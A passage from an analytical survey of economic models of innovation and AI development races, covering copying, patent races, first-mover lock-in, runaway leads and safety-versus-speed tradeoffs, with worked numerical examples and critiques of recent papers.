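The table below shows the results of these formulas with the profits for fierce competition. The last column shows how many times a year either firm takes a step that nobody has taken before.

| Copying rate, h | Effort when level, n | Effort when behind, e | Share of time level | New steps a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
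| 0 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 20% | 1.60 |
| 1 | 3.12 | 1.42 | 28% | 1.75 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.74 | 48% | 1.93 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 81% | 1.54 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 96% | 0.76 |

Copying makes firms work less hard in every position, but it also keeps them level more of the time, and new steps come only from level firms. Up to a copying rate of about 3, at which copying alone would end a lead after four months on average, the extra time spent level outweighs the lost effort. Above that rate, the lost effort outweighs the extra time spent level, and the technology advances more slowly. Aghion and his co-authors concluded in 2001 that a little imitation almost always speeds up growth and too much slows it down.

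The best copying rate depends on the made-up profits, and is only about 1 when competition is soft. The inverted U between competition and innovation is also shallow in this version. At a copying rate of 1, the firms take 1.75 new steps a year if each earns 5 when they are level, 1.76 if each earns 3.5 and 1.70 if each earns nothing.

The simplified model assumes that a firm can't get more than one step ahead, so it has no reason to do research while it leads. Copying helps by getting the leader to do research again. It helps less if the leader would have kept doing research anyway, as it does in Grossman and Shapiro's race.

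In *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation* (2012), Daron Acemoglu and Ufuk Akcigit let leads grow longer than one step and asked how strongly patents should protect firms with leads of different sizes. In their calculations, the best policy protected firms more strongly the further ahead they were, even though a firm that is far ahead seems the most likely to be idle. This policy also did better than full protection for everyone. Under it, a firm with a short lead risks being copied and can reduce that risk by getting further ahead, so strong protection for long leads motivates every firm that hasn't got there yet.

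Acemoglu and Akcigit judged policies by growth and welfare. Their reasoning also suggests that a moat that protects only firms far ahead gives a leader with a close rival a strong incentive to work harder.

### Challengers and incumbents

A firm can lead the market without leading the research for the next product. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that such an incumbent would usually win the next patent. They treated the race as an auction for the patent. A monopolist that earns 10 a month, and would earn 2 if a challenger won the patent, will bid up to the value of 8 a month to keep its position. The challenger would also earn 2 if it won, so it will bid only up to the value of 2 a month.

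Jennifer Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983) reached the opposite result for innovations big enough to make the old product worthless. Whichever firm succeeds first takes the whole market, so both gain the same by coming first instead of second. But the incumbent keeps earning its old profits until one of them succeeds, and its own research brings the end of those profits closer, so it has less reason than its rival to invest in research.

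Suppose the old product earns the incumbent 6 a year and the new one will earn its owner 10 a year. The interest rate is 10 percent, and a yearly success rate of h costs each firm 200h² a year. In equilibrium the incumbent spends 4.8 a year and the challenger 6.75, and the challenger is slightly more likely to win.

Vickers recounts that, in the debate that followed, Gilbert and Newbery attributed the difference to assumptions about the order in which the firms move, not to uncertainty. Vickers thought that no assumption about the order was fully satisfactory if firms had to choose their research effort once and for all. An incumbent's incentive also depends on the kind of innovation. If it expects to share its market after losing, it has a strong reason to innovate first, but if the new product will replace its own, it has a reason to delay.

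Rasmusen made a related point about Reinganum's later model of a series of patents. The incumbent in that model has sales to lose but no head start on the next invention, unlike a firm that leads because it knows more and whose knowledge helps it make the next invention.

### Copying the last step and copying the next one

The two-stage race can reconcile these models with the ones in which copying weakens effort. Once both firms have finished the first stage, each firm's effort is 3.37 if only the winner gets the final prize. If the loser can copy the final product too, so that first place is worth 6 and second place 5, each firm's effort is only 0.60. Level rivals race hard because the winner can keep the next step to itself for a while.

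The first stage complicates this because firms can foresee copying. If each firm knows that its rival will get the first-stage result immediately, neither gains by finishing that stage itself instead of leaving it to the other.

| What a rival can copy at once | Effort per firm in the first stage | Effort per firm once level | Expected wait for the final product (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.79 | 3.37 | 0.64 |
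| The first stage only | 0.30 | 3.37 | 1.82 |
| Both stages | 0.37 | 0.60 | 2.19 |

Copying the first stage alone nearly triples the wait, even though it makes the second stage faster. But if one firm has finished the first stage and its rival then steals the result, which neither had planned for, the remaining wait falls from 0.36 years to 0.15. This is because the first-stage effort has already been made, and the theft leaves the two firms tied with a protected prize still to win.

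Grossman and Shapiro considered a leader that sells its first-stage result to the follower. The sale makes both firms work harder on the second stage. The prospect of a sale can speed up or slow down the first stage, depending on how the firms would split the gains.

The two-stage example makes copying look especially harmful because the first-stage result has no value of its own. In step-by-step innovation, each step earns money while the lead lasts, so level firms still have a reason to take the next step if copying is moderately slow. Some copying therefore speeds up progress there but slows it in the two-stage race. Copying that is fast enough slows progress in both, and it also weakens effort in Doraszelski's model with leads.

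So we can't tell from a follower's catch-up speed alone whether it makes the leader hurry. If a rival reaches the current frontier six months late and would need another six months to match the next advance, whoever makes that advance first gets a lead worth racing for, but if the rival could match it within days, there is almost no lead to win. Firms also have to guess this lead time before anyone has made the advance, and they will race if they expect a moat, even if it later fails.

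## Models of lock-in and leads that widen by themselves

Firms also race to launch technologies they already know how to build. Waiting would give a firm time to improve its product, but if customers get locked in, a rival that launches first may keep most of them.

### Undercutting on the launch date

In 1985 Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole published a model of two firms deciding when to adopt a new technology whose cost falls over time. The first to adopt earns more, so each firm has a reason to move just before the other. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, applies this pre-emption game to AI.

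Qi assumes that an AI model improves until the firm releases it and then stops improving. The first firm to release gets more than half the market, because of lock-in and name recognition. A firm earns its market share multiplied by the quality of its model, less the interest it loses by waiting. In Qi's example, quality after t years is 1 − e^(−t), so a model reaches 63 percent of its full quality in one year and 86 percent in two. The interest rate is 10 percent, and the first firm gets 70 percent of the market.

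A firm with no rival would release after 2.4 years, when further work no longer covers the interest. The whole market is then worth 0.715. With two firms, the undercutting goes like this:

1. If both plan to release at 2.4 years, they split the market and earn 0.36 each.
2. By releasing a day sooner, one of them gets 70 percent instead of half and earns 0.50. Its model is hardly any worse.
3. The other can release a day before that, and so on. Each day costs some quality, and the cost per day grows as the dates get earlier.
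4. A firm that comes second has no more reason to hurry. It releases at 2.4 years and earns 30 percent of 0.715, or 0.21.
5. The undercutting stops when first place is worth no more than second. That happens at 0.38 years, when the model has 32 percent of its full quality.

Fudenberg and Tirole called this rent equalization, because the effort to be first uses up the whole gain from being first. Together the firms earn 0.43, though they could have earned 0.715 by waiting. The table applies the same formulas to other degrees of lock-in.

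| First firm's share | First release (years) | Quality at first release | Earnings per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| 55% | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

If lock-in gives the first firm 55 percent of the market instead of half, the wait before release falls by more than half. This happens because a firm near its best release date loses almost nothing by releasing slightly early.

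Two of Qi's conclusions don't follow from the model. Qi concludes that both firms release at 0.38 years and that releases cluster, citing four big AI releases in November 2025 as confirmation. But two firms that released together at 0.38 years would earn only 0.15 each, so either would do better to wait and take the smaller share, which is worth 0.21. The model predicts one early release and one much later.

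The equations in Qi's proof imply that a compulsory waiting period between finishing a model and releasing it would delay the release without changing the model's quality. The wait reduces both firms' earnings by the same proportion, so it gives neither a reason to finish earlier. This contradicts Qi's claim that the policy backfires because firms would finish earlier to keep their place and so release worse models.

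The example is more useful for showing why firms release too early. Qi counts the public harm from a poor model as the square of its shortfall in quality, and calculates that release at 2.64 years would be best for society. A firm without competitors that ignored this harm would release at 2.40 years. When firms compete, the first release comes at 0.38 years, so nearly all the haste comes from competition for customers. Charging firms for the harm delays the first release only to 0.78 years.

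A firm with a slower rival can wait longer before releasing its model, because it only has to release before its rival would. Suppose one firm improves its model half as fast as the other. The slower firm would not want to release first before 0.62 years, so the faster firm can wait until just before then instead of releasing at 0.38 years. This contradicts Qi's conclusion that a faster firm races harder.

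Adding rivals has a less certain effect. If the first firm still gets 70 percent when a third firm joins, Qi's formula gives a first release at 0.17 years, because the two later firms have to share the remaining 30 percent. If the first firm instead got half and the other two a quarter each, the first release would come at 0.47 years, later than with two firms.

The market shares are the weakest part of the model. A firm that releases at 32 percent of full quality keeps 70 percent of the market against a rival at 91 percent, and customers never react to the difference. If they did, firms would wait longer to release. Qi also leaves out two reasons to release sooner. A firm can improve its product after release, and it has the market to itself until the rival arrives.

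### Waiting to see what happens to a rival

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study firms that, unlike Qi's, have to find out how good their models are and how much harm they will do. Each of two firms has an AI technology that may be unsafe. It can launch now, or test privately for one period and then decide whether to launch. A launch shows everybody whether that technology is safe, and the firm withdraws it if it isn't. Private tests never flag a safe technology as unsafe but may miss an unsafe one. If a firm launches alone and its product is safe, it keeps more than half the market when the rival joins later.

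Suppose two firms each develop a technology that has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe. A safe product earns 1 per period for a firm without rivals, and an unsafe one costs the firm 1, so an untested launch loses 0.10 on average. If private tests are perfect, the firms learn nothing extra by launching, so both would earn most by testing first. The only reward for launching early is a larger share of the later market if both products are safe. If the correlation between the two firms' risks is one half, whether they launch early depends on how much of the market the first mover keeps.

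- If it keeps more than 81 percent, each firm launches at once whatever the other does.
- Between 65 and 81 percent, each firm launches if it expects the other to launch, and otherwise both test.
- Below 65 percent, both test.

In the middle range, a firm has a smaller expected loss if it joins a rival's launch than if it launches alone, because two firms that launch together split the market and the loss equally. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. Each firm earns 0.24 if both launch and 0.29 if both test, so each would prefer that neither launched.

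The race is more likely when the technologies resemble each other. For each firm to launch regardless, the first mover would have to keep 99 percent of the market if the risks were unrelated, but only 72 percent if both technologies were safe or unsafe together. Similar technologies are more often safe at the same time, so the firms are more likely to share the market, and the size of each firm's share matters more.

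A firm can also learn from its rival's launch when their technologies are similar. In the next example, the two technologies are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 60 percent chance that they are unsafe, and private tests catch three-quarters of unsafe products. The table gives one firm's expected earnings.

| | First mover keeps 60% | First mover keeps 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait and test | 0.07 | 0.07 |
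| It launches, the rival waits | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| It waits, the rival launches | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Both launch | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With weak lock-in, a firm that launches alone earns less than it would if both waited, while its rival learns whether the technology is safe without having to launch. So neither firm launches, although the two would earn more in total if at least one did. With strong lock-in, each firm earns more by launching whatever its rival does, so both launch.

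This is a waiting game like those that copying causes, except that the follower learns about safety from the leader. Stronger lock-in ends it only when the technology is unlikely enough to be unsafe. In the main case, where an unsafe product costs the firm as much as a safe one earns, the strength of lock-in no longer affects which problem arises once the chance of an unsafe technology exceeds two-thirds. Above about 73 percent, no firm launches early.

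Choi and colleagues judge the delay by the firms' joint profits. They find that if the public would suffer much more than the firms, society usually does best when both wait, so the waiting game would do some good. They also calculate how much liability would make a firm weigh the public's gains and losses correctly. If customers gain as much from a safe product as the firm does, for example, the firm should pay for half of any harm. Even then, two firms may launch too early in order to win customers. Choi and colleagues suggest weakening first-mover advantages directly, and regulating launches where governments can't do that.

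First movers in AI may have an advantage because companies can improve their models with data from users, better models help build the next ones, and assistants that know a user's habits are hard to replace. Hagiu and Wright argue that the data advantage may be weak if rivals can get similar data or if learning soon levels off.

### Leads that feed themselves

In both of these models the first mover's share is a fixed number. But a lead might grow if the leader can use what it earns from its technology to get further ahead. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) examines when this would happen between two countries or blocs with AI that can do any work a human can.

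Sytsma tracks three gaps between leader and follower: how good their AI is, how widely they deploy it, and how much hardware they have to run it. A fourth gap, in ordinary capital, matters when investment is slow. Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms, so doubling a gap turns a lead of 2 to 1 into one of 4 to 1. Once the initial head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps change each year as follows:

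change in technology gap = −a × technology gap + b × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = c × technology gap − d × deployment gap

Here a and d are the rates at which the technology gap and the deployment gap close by themselves as the follower learns. The number b is how much the leader's technology gains from wider use, and c is how much better technology widens use. Both gaps keep growing if b × c is larger than a × d. If a is 0.15 a year and d is 0.20, values of 0.2 for b and c are enough, but the gaps would take about 26 years to double.

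Wider deployment eventually runs into a shortage of chips and data centres, and then the leader's income matters more. A richer leader buys more hardware, which lets it deploy more AI, learn more and earn more. The lead widens if

b × m > a × (g − m)

where g is the rate at which a hardware gap closes and m is how strongly a lead in income adds to the hardware gap. With a at 0.15, g at 0.20 and m at 0.05, learning from use has to be above 0.45. If m is only 0.01, learning would have to be 2.85, almost three times the highest value that Sytsma allows. This route therefore needs the leader to put a large part of its income into hardware. Sytsma's range for m corresponds to spending between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP a year, from roughly the level of cloud spending in 2025 to a wartime mobilisation.

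The third route is through AI research and doesn't depend on deployment. If better AI speeds up that research enough, *a* becomes negative and the technology gap widens by itself.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly drawn numbers. Head starts lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted quickly or slowly. The leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years in 2,024 runs, or 51 percent. The share ranged from 39 percent, with a three-month head start and slowly adjusting capital, to 62 percent, with a 24-month head start and quickly adjusting capital. In about a fifth of the runs the lead disappeared, regardless of the head start's length. In the rest, the gap was still widening after 20 years, but the leader was on average only 30 percent richer.

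An online summary with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives 82 runs out of 4,000 in which lasting dominance came from accumulation alone, without AI speeding up its own improvement. The report's figures agree. Hardware investment accounts for 80 of these runs and learning from deployment for the other two. The other 1,942 runs that reached the 100-fold gap all had a self-reinforcing technology gap.

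Those counts depend heavily on how often Sytsma drew a technology gap that widens by itself. The gap's own growth rate was drawn uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five runs out of eight.

| Technology gap on its own | Runs (approximate) | Reached a 100-fold gap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widens | 2,500 | 1,942 | 78% |
| Closes | 1,500 | 82 | 5% |

The 51 percent is largely a result of the range Sytsma chose. The 5 percent figure is more relevant to someone who doubts that AI will speed up its own development enough to outpace imitators, and the 78 percent figure to someone who expects it to.

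### Measured and assumed numbers

Sytsma is open about how little evidence there is for some of the ranges.

| What the number describes | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | 0.3 | Long statistical record |
| Rate at which a deployment gap closes | 0.09 to 0.36 a year | Spread of smartphones |
| Rate at which a hardware gap closes | 0.10 to 0.37 a year | Building times for chip plants and data centres |
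| Fastest rate at which a technology gap closes | 0.30 a year | How quickly research knowledge goes out of date |
| Fastest rate at which a technology gap widens by itself | 0.50 a year | Estimates of AI speeding up software research, scaled by two assumed fractions |
| Technology's gain from use, and use's gain from better technology | 0 to 1 | Assumed |
| Head start in each gap | 0 to 1 a year | Assumed |

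The model's best-supported numbers have the least effect on its results. For example, lowering capital's share of income to 0.1 changes the share of runs with a widening lead by less than one percentage point. The 0.50 has the most effect, and its basis is shaky. Sytsma starts from an estimate that effective computing power from better software doubles every six months, and assumes that automated research makes this four times faster. Half of the extra speed counts towards the technology gap, and a quarter of that survives imitation. This gives a constant amount by which the leader's technology outpaces the follower's each year, but in the model Sytsma multiplies it by the size of the gap. That is a stronger assumption than a constant advantage in speed, because it makes the leader pull away faster and faster.

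The rates also stay the same however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster from further behind, a runaway lead would level off at a very large size. The model has no third countries or alliances, and its AI never fails or escapes control. The leader and the follower don't choose how hard to race, so the simulations describe what a lead might be worth once somebody has it.

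The papers by Qi and by Choi and colleagues rely even more on assumptions. The launch dates in both depend on the first mover's share, but neither paper measures it, and both mostly use illustrative values.

### Acting on a belief that leads last

Suppose the two firms in the Lee and Wilde race expect the winner to get 10 and the loser 0, as under a perfect patent, when the real prizes are 6 and 5. The technology then arrives after 0.15 years on average instead of 0.83, and each firm's expected value falls from 4.80 to 3.76. They still make money, so the mistake may not be obvious even in hindsight.

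One firm's overestimate of lock-in can also push a better-informed rival to launch without testing. In the first example from Choi and colleagues, suppose the first mover would really keep 70 percent of the market, but one firm believes the figure is 90. That firm launches whatever the other does. The better-informed firm would have preferred that both test, but once its rival is certain to launch, it earns more by launching too. If the true figure were 60 percent, the better-informed firm would still test its product first. So one firm's false belief makes the other launch only if the real lock-in is strong enough.

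A party that believes leads widen by themselves has a reason to hurry even when it is behind. Sytsma simulated a follower that waits until the leader is five times as rich, then restricts the leader's access to hardware and slows its research. The strongest form of this response prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the runs where accumulation drove the lead, but in only 12 percent of those where the technology gap widened itself. Sytsma also found that weak measures taken early often do more than strong ones taken late. A follower that can't tell which kind of lead it faces may therefore act on a small lead that would have disappeared by itself.

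## Models in which the technology endangers everyone

A leader that slows down to make a dangerous technology safer gives its follower time to catch up. Economists and political scientists have built several models of this choice. In most of them, the follower can't copy the leader's discoveries. But most of these models also include a value for second place, which copying would change.

### Safety and the size of the lead

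*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI avoids a disaster, and the losing teams' precautions make no difference.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

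Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.8. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can win by dropping its own just below 0.3. Its expected payoff is then almost 0.3, compared with 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if it lets the leader win, so it cuts its safety and wins. If the leader chooses 0.25, the follower would have to drop to 0.05 to win. Its expected payoff is 0.05 either way, so it has no reason to try. The highest safety level the leader can choose and still win is therefore 0.25. In general, the winner's safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

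Enmity in this model is the gap between first and second place when the AI works. The model doesn't include copying, but copying would reduce the part of enmity that comes from money. If fast copying after the race cut enmity from 0.8 to 0.2 and the lead stayed at 0.2, the leader could raise its safety from 0.25 to 1, which is complete safety. If the follower also used what it copied during the race to close the lead to 0.05, the leader's safety would fall back to 0.25. Copying would do little to reduce enmity that comes from national rivalry or from distrust of what the winner would do with the technology.

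Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, because the best team then has a smaller lead over the second best. The table applies the paper's formulas to teams whose capabilities are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
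| Teams know only their own capability | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Teams know everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about their positions in the race. A team has a reason to take more risk if it knows that it is behind or that it leads by only a little. Doubling the importance of capability relative to safety, so that capability ranges from 0 to 2, lowers the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 percent for two teams with full information and an enmity of 1.

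Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that splitting an industry among more firms makes it more dangerous. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it comes. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect to lose by achieving AGI. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that size. Their explanation depends on the number of firms and their resources, not on copying.

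Mergers would reduce the danger in both models. But they also create a firm with a stronger hold on the market, which in the patent-race models gives outsiders a reason to try harder to replace it. Neither paper's result depends on how many outsiders there might be.

### Followers with little to lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, and the most capable team always wins. In reality, a follower may deploy an inferior version before the leader has finished. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied this possibility in a working draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, and found that a follower that catches up with the leader can become more careful.

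In this model, two states learn about a technology in three steps, each only from its own research. A state that reaches the third step can use the technology without any danger. Before that, it can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, where e is less than 1. If there is a disaster, both states get −1.

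In one setting of the model, deploying the most capable version a state can build carries an 11 percent risk of disaster, and deploying the version one step below it carries a 1 percent risk. A state at the first step can deploy only at the 11 percent risk. A state at the second step knows more, so it can deploy something just as powerful as the first state's version at a 1 percent risk.

Suppose both states are at the second step. If neither deploys until the technology is safe, each has an even chance of losing and so expects −e/2. A state that deploys the weaker version ends the race with probability p, so it avoids an expected loss of p × e/2 but accepts a 1 percent chance of disaster. It therefore deploys if p × e exceeds 0.02. If p is 10 percent, both states deploy when the enmity e is 0.5, since p × e is 0.05, and both wait when e is 0.1.

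The follower needs a much stronger reason to deploy at 11 percent than it would need at 1 percent. This produces three cases:

- If enmity is low or early versions rarely work, nobody deploys until the technology is safe, whether the states are level or not.
- At moderate levels, the follower waits while it is behind but both states deploy once they are level. Catching up makes a disaster more likely.
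- If enmity is high and early versions often work, the follower gambles while it is behind. Catching up makes a disaster less likely, because the former follower can get the same performance at a lower risk.

A very distant follower is the least dangerous, since its technology is too poor to be worth deploying. So as a follower gets closer, it may first become more dangerous and then less so. Stafford and colleagues point out that other countries could in principle reduce the danger by helping the follower catch up or by helping the leader extend its lead. They prefer efforts to reduce enmity, which never increase the danger in their model.

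They also considered a world in which states can't keep secrets from each other. Openness would leave two bitter rivals evenly matched, which could make them more careful. It would also make followers that are too weak to gamble strong enough to do so. A state with a temporary lead in a military technology would have a reason to use it before its rivals learned to match it. The patent-race models lack this effect, because in them a shorter lead is simply less valuable.

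Making the technology safer can also increase the danger. With an enmity of 0.3, neither state deploys its most capable version if the risk of doing so is above about 20 percent, but both deploy it at every stage if the risk is below about 17 percent. Lowering the risk from just above 20 percent to just below 17 percent therefore makes the race more likely to end in disaster. Further improvements do reduce the danger, because the states are already deploying as recklessly as they can.

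### When the danger cancels out

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a very large danger would not stop parties from deploying, because a party faces the same danger whether it leads or follows.

Let π be the probability that the technology is safe when somebody deploys it, V its total value, I the leader's cost, and D the harm that a disaster does to each party. If the technology is safe, the follower gets a share S of its value. The payoffs are

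leader: (1 − S)·π·V − (1 − π)·D − I

follower: S·π·V − (1 − π)·D

Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's gives π·(1 − 2S)·V − I. The harm D cancels out because both parties suffer it whoever deploys. The table uses π = 0.8, V = 100 and I = 10.

| Follower's share S | Leader, D = 100 | Follower, D = 100 | Leader, D = 1,000 | Follower, D = 1,000 | Gain from leading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
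| 0 | 50 | −20 | −130 | −200 | 70 |
| 0.3 | 26 | 4 | −154 | −176 | 22 |
| 0.44 | 15 | 15 | −165 | −165 | 0 |

When D is 1,000, a party that deploys first expects to lose 130. It deploys anyway if it thinks its rival is about to, because it would lose 200 by following. Tan calls the range of V for which this happens the suicide region. If the follower gets nothing, the region runs from 12.5, where leading starts to beat following, to 262.5, where the leader stops expecting a loss. A larger D raises only the upper end.

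Sharing the prize reduces the gain from leading, which disappears when the follower gets about 44 percent. In Tan's model, the follower gets its share without copying, for example through a treaty that redistributes the profits. Fast copying would raise S in much the same way. It would also start price competition, which would reduce V and shrink the gain from leading further.

The danger cancels out only if each party assumes that somebody will deploy. If neither deploys, both get 0, so a party that trusted its rival to wait would also wait rather than deploy and lose 130. In the table's example with nothing for the follower, waiting is the better response to a rival that waits once D is above 350. Below that, deploying is better whatever the rival does. With a follower's share of 0.3, the threshold falls to 230, so a larger follower's share also makes it easier for both parties to wait.

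Tan mentions a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint by both sides is stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that their model describes the time before a race, and that once a race has begun each party has to assume that its rival is speeding up. But the dispute is over whether rivals in a race make that assumption. Tan also compares the payoffs at a single moment and leaves for future work the value of waiting to learn more about safety, although π rises with time in his model. So his result is best read as describing parties that have already lost hope that their rivals will wait.

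The danger itself can give a party a reason to hurry if it believes it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a party thinks that its own version would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. When D is 1,000, this difference raises its gain from leading by 100, from 70 to 170. Even if the follower got half of the prize, the party would still gain 95 by deploying first. Fast followers do little to weaken such a party's incentive to race, because it is racing to keep a rival it considers careless from going first, not to win the prize. Tan observes that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk have all justified their companies' work in roughly these terms.

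Tan's other remedy is to make the leader put up a deposit that it loses if the technology turns out to be unsafe. The deposit has to be twice D for a private party to choose as a planner acting for both would, and nobody could pay that if D stood for global ruin. A smaller deposit would remove the gain from leading shown in the table. A deposit of 350 is enough if the follower gets nothing, and 110 is enough if its share is 0.3.

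He also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race, since the winner would still take nearly everything. His formula supports this prediction if the disaster only raises people's estimates of D. If it also convinced both parties that π was 0.4 instead of 0.8, the gain from leading would fall from 70 to 30.

### Leaders that wait for their rivals

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms compete with no end point, and each can respond over time to what the other does. Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1, so capability can be measured in years of full-speed work. Before a disaster, a firm's yearly profit is exp(α·A_own − β·A_rival), where A_own is its own capability and A_rival is its rival's. α is how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β is how much it loses from its rival's. Safety work advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. While the more advanced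 firm is ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time.

The firms can't copy each other. Since neither can go faster than 1, a follower catches up only if the leader slows down.

In an invented example, α is 0.5 and β is 0.45, so a year of progress by one firm alone raises its profit by 65 percent, while a year of progress by both raises each firm's profit by only 5 percent. Safety advances at half of full speed, the interest rate is 10 percent, and the risk of disaster is the same however far the firms are beyond safety. With these values, the model has three regions.

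| Yearly risk of disaster while beyond safety | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5%, which is (1 − g)(α − β) | Race only |
| Between 2.5% and 25% | Race or pace |
| Above 25%, which is (1 − g)α | Pace, but not race at all times |

In the region of lowest danger, a firm that races forever earns at least what it would earn if both firms raced, whatever its rival does. This minimum is more than it would earn if both paced, so pacing can't last.

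In the middle region, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. At a risk of 10 percent a year, two equally advanced firms on the edge of safety are each worth 13.3 years of current profit if both pace and 6.7 if both race. Racing is still an equilibrium. A leader facing a rival that never slows can gain two years of safety by giving up one year of progress. Avoiding a 10 percent risk in each of those two years is worth 0.2 on a logarithmic scale, but the leader loses 0.5 on the same scale in profit, because the rival keeps the ground it gains. The two balance only when the risk reaches 25 percent a year.

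In the equilibrium with pacing, the leader pauses to let safety or its rival catch up, and the follower always races until it is level with the leader. The two firms then wait for safety to catch up and move forward with it. The table shows the value of the leader's position, in years of its current profit, if the leader starts exactly at the edge of safety and the risk is still 10 percent.

| Leader's head start | Slow down and let the follower catch up | Race forever |
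|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| 1 year | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| 2 years | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 3 years | 5.0 | 6.7 |

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader slows down if its head start is less than about 1.8 years. With a longer one, it would have to give up too much before the safe period with its rival began. So a close follower makes the leader more careful, the opposite of its effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a leader that is overtaken once loses everything. Fudenberg and Koh's leader knows that its rival will also slow down after drawing level, and that the race will then continue.

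This also gives the follower a reason to hurry, because if it were slow, the leader would have to wait longer and might prefer to race. In this equilibrium the leader waits because the follower moves quickly, even though that speed might alarm people who want a dangerous technology to arrive slowly.

The firms don't always pace, even when both would like to. If they are level but their technology is so far ahead of safety that safety would take more than about eight years to catch up, both race permanently. During a pause, they would give up growth and still face the danger of what they had already built.

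Fudenberg and Koh also show that the threat of a race can keep firms to an agreement. Unless the danger is high enough to rule out racing, permanent pacing is possible if and only if it is worth more to both firms than racing. Each firm paces while the other does, and both race forever after any breach. A follower has to be close enough for this threat to matter, and each firm has to notice a breach quickly.

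Suppose that moats were weaker, so that rivals could match part of each advance, and that this halved α to 0.25 and reduced β to 0.20. Growth when both firms advance would not change, so pacing would still become possible at a risk of 2.5 percent. But racing would stop being an equilibrium at 12.5 percent instead of 25. Fast followers would therefore make racing harder to sustain without making pacing less attractive. This is only an analogy, since the model doesn't include copying and a real copier would also close the gap.

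Speeding up safety work has a bigger effect. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.9 with the original α and β, the boundaries would fall to 0.5 and 5 percent, and a risk of 10 percent would be enough to end permanent racing. But if the danger starts at zero and grows with distance, some racing equilibria survive even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms do.

The firms in this model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

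### Paying a follower to hold back

A leader could also offer its follower something in return for stopping. Stafford and Trager (2022) examine such a deal in *The IAEA Solution*, another working draft. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't building bombs.

In one model, two states make discoveries at random while they do research. Each discovery has some chance of being the breakthrough that ends the race. Until then, a state earns more from knowledge that only it has than from knowledge that both have. Research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. The follower can't copy the leader's knowledge, but the leader can choose to share it.

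Under the deal, the follower stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader is then certain to reach the breakthrough first. The follower keeps gaining knowledge without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

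The size of the gap decides whether both will accept. In one example, winning is worth 1 per period and losing costs 4.

- With the leader one discovery ahead, the follower refuses, because it has a good chance of winning the race.
- Two discoveries ahead, both accept.
- Three or more ahead, the leader refuses. It will probably win anyway and would rather keep its knowledge.

If losing lowers the payoff by only 1 per period instead of 4, the follower would accept restraint at any gap, but the leader never would, because the follower is less of a threat. A bigger prize can therefore make restraint easier to arrange, contrary to the usual argument that a larger W − L makes agreements harder to keep. This holds only when the leader needs protection against being overtaken.

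When early discoveries are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up without a deal, as distant followers do in the stage races. When early discoveries are worth a lot, no deal is possible, whatever the gap, because both states want to keep making discoveries for their own sake.

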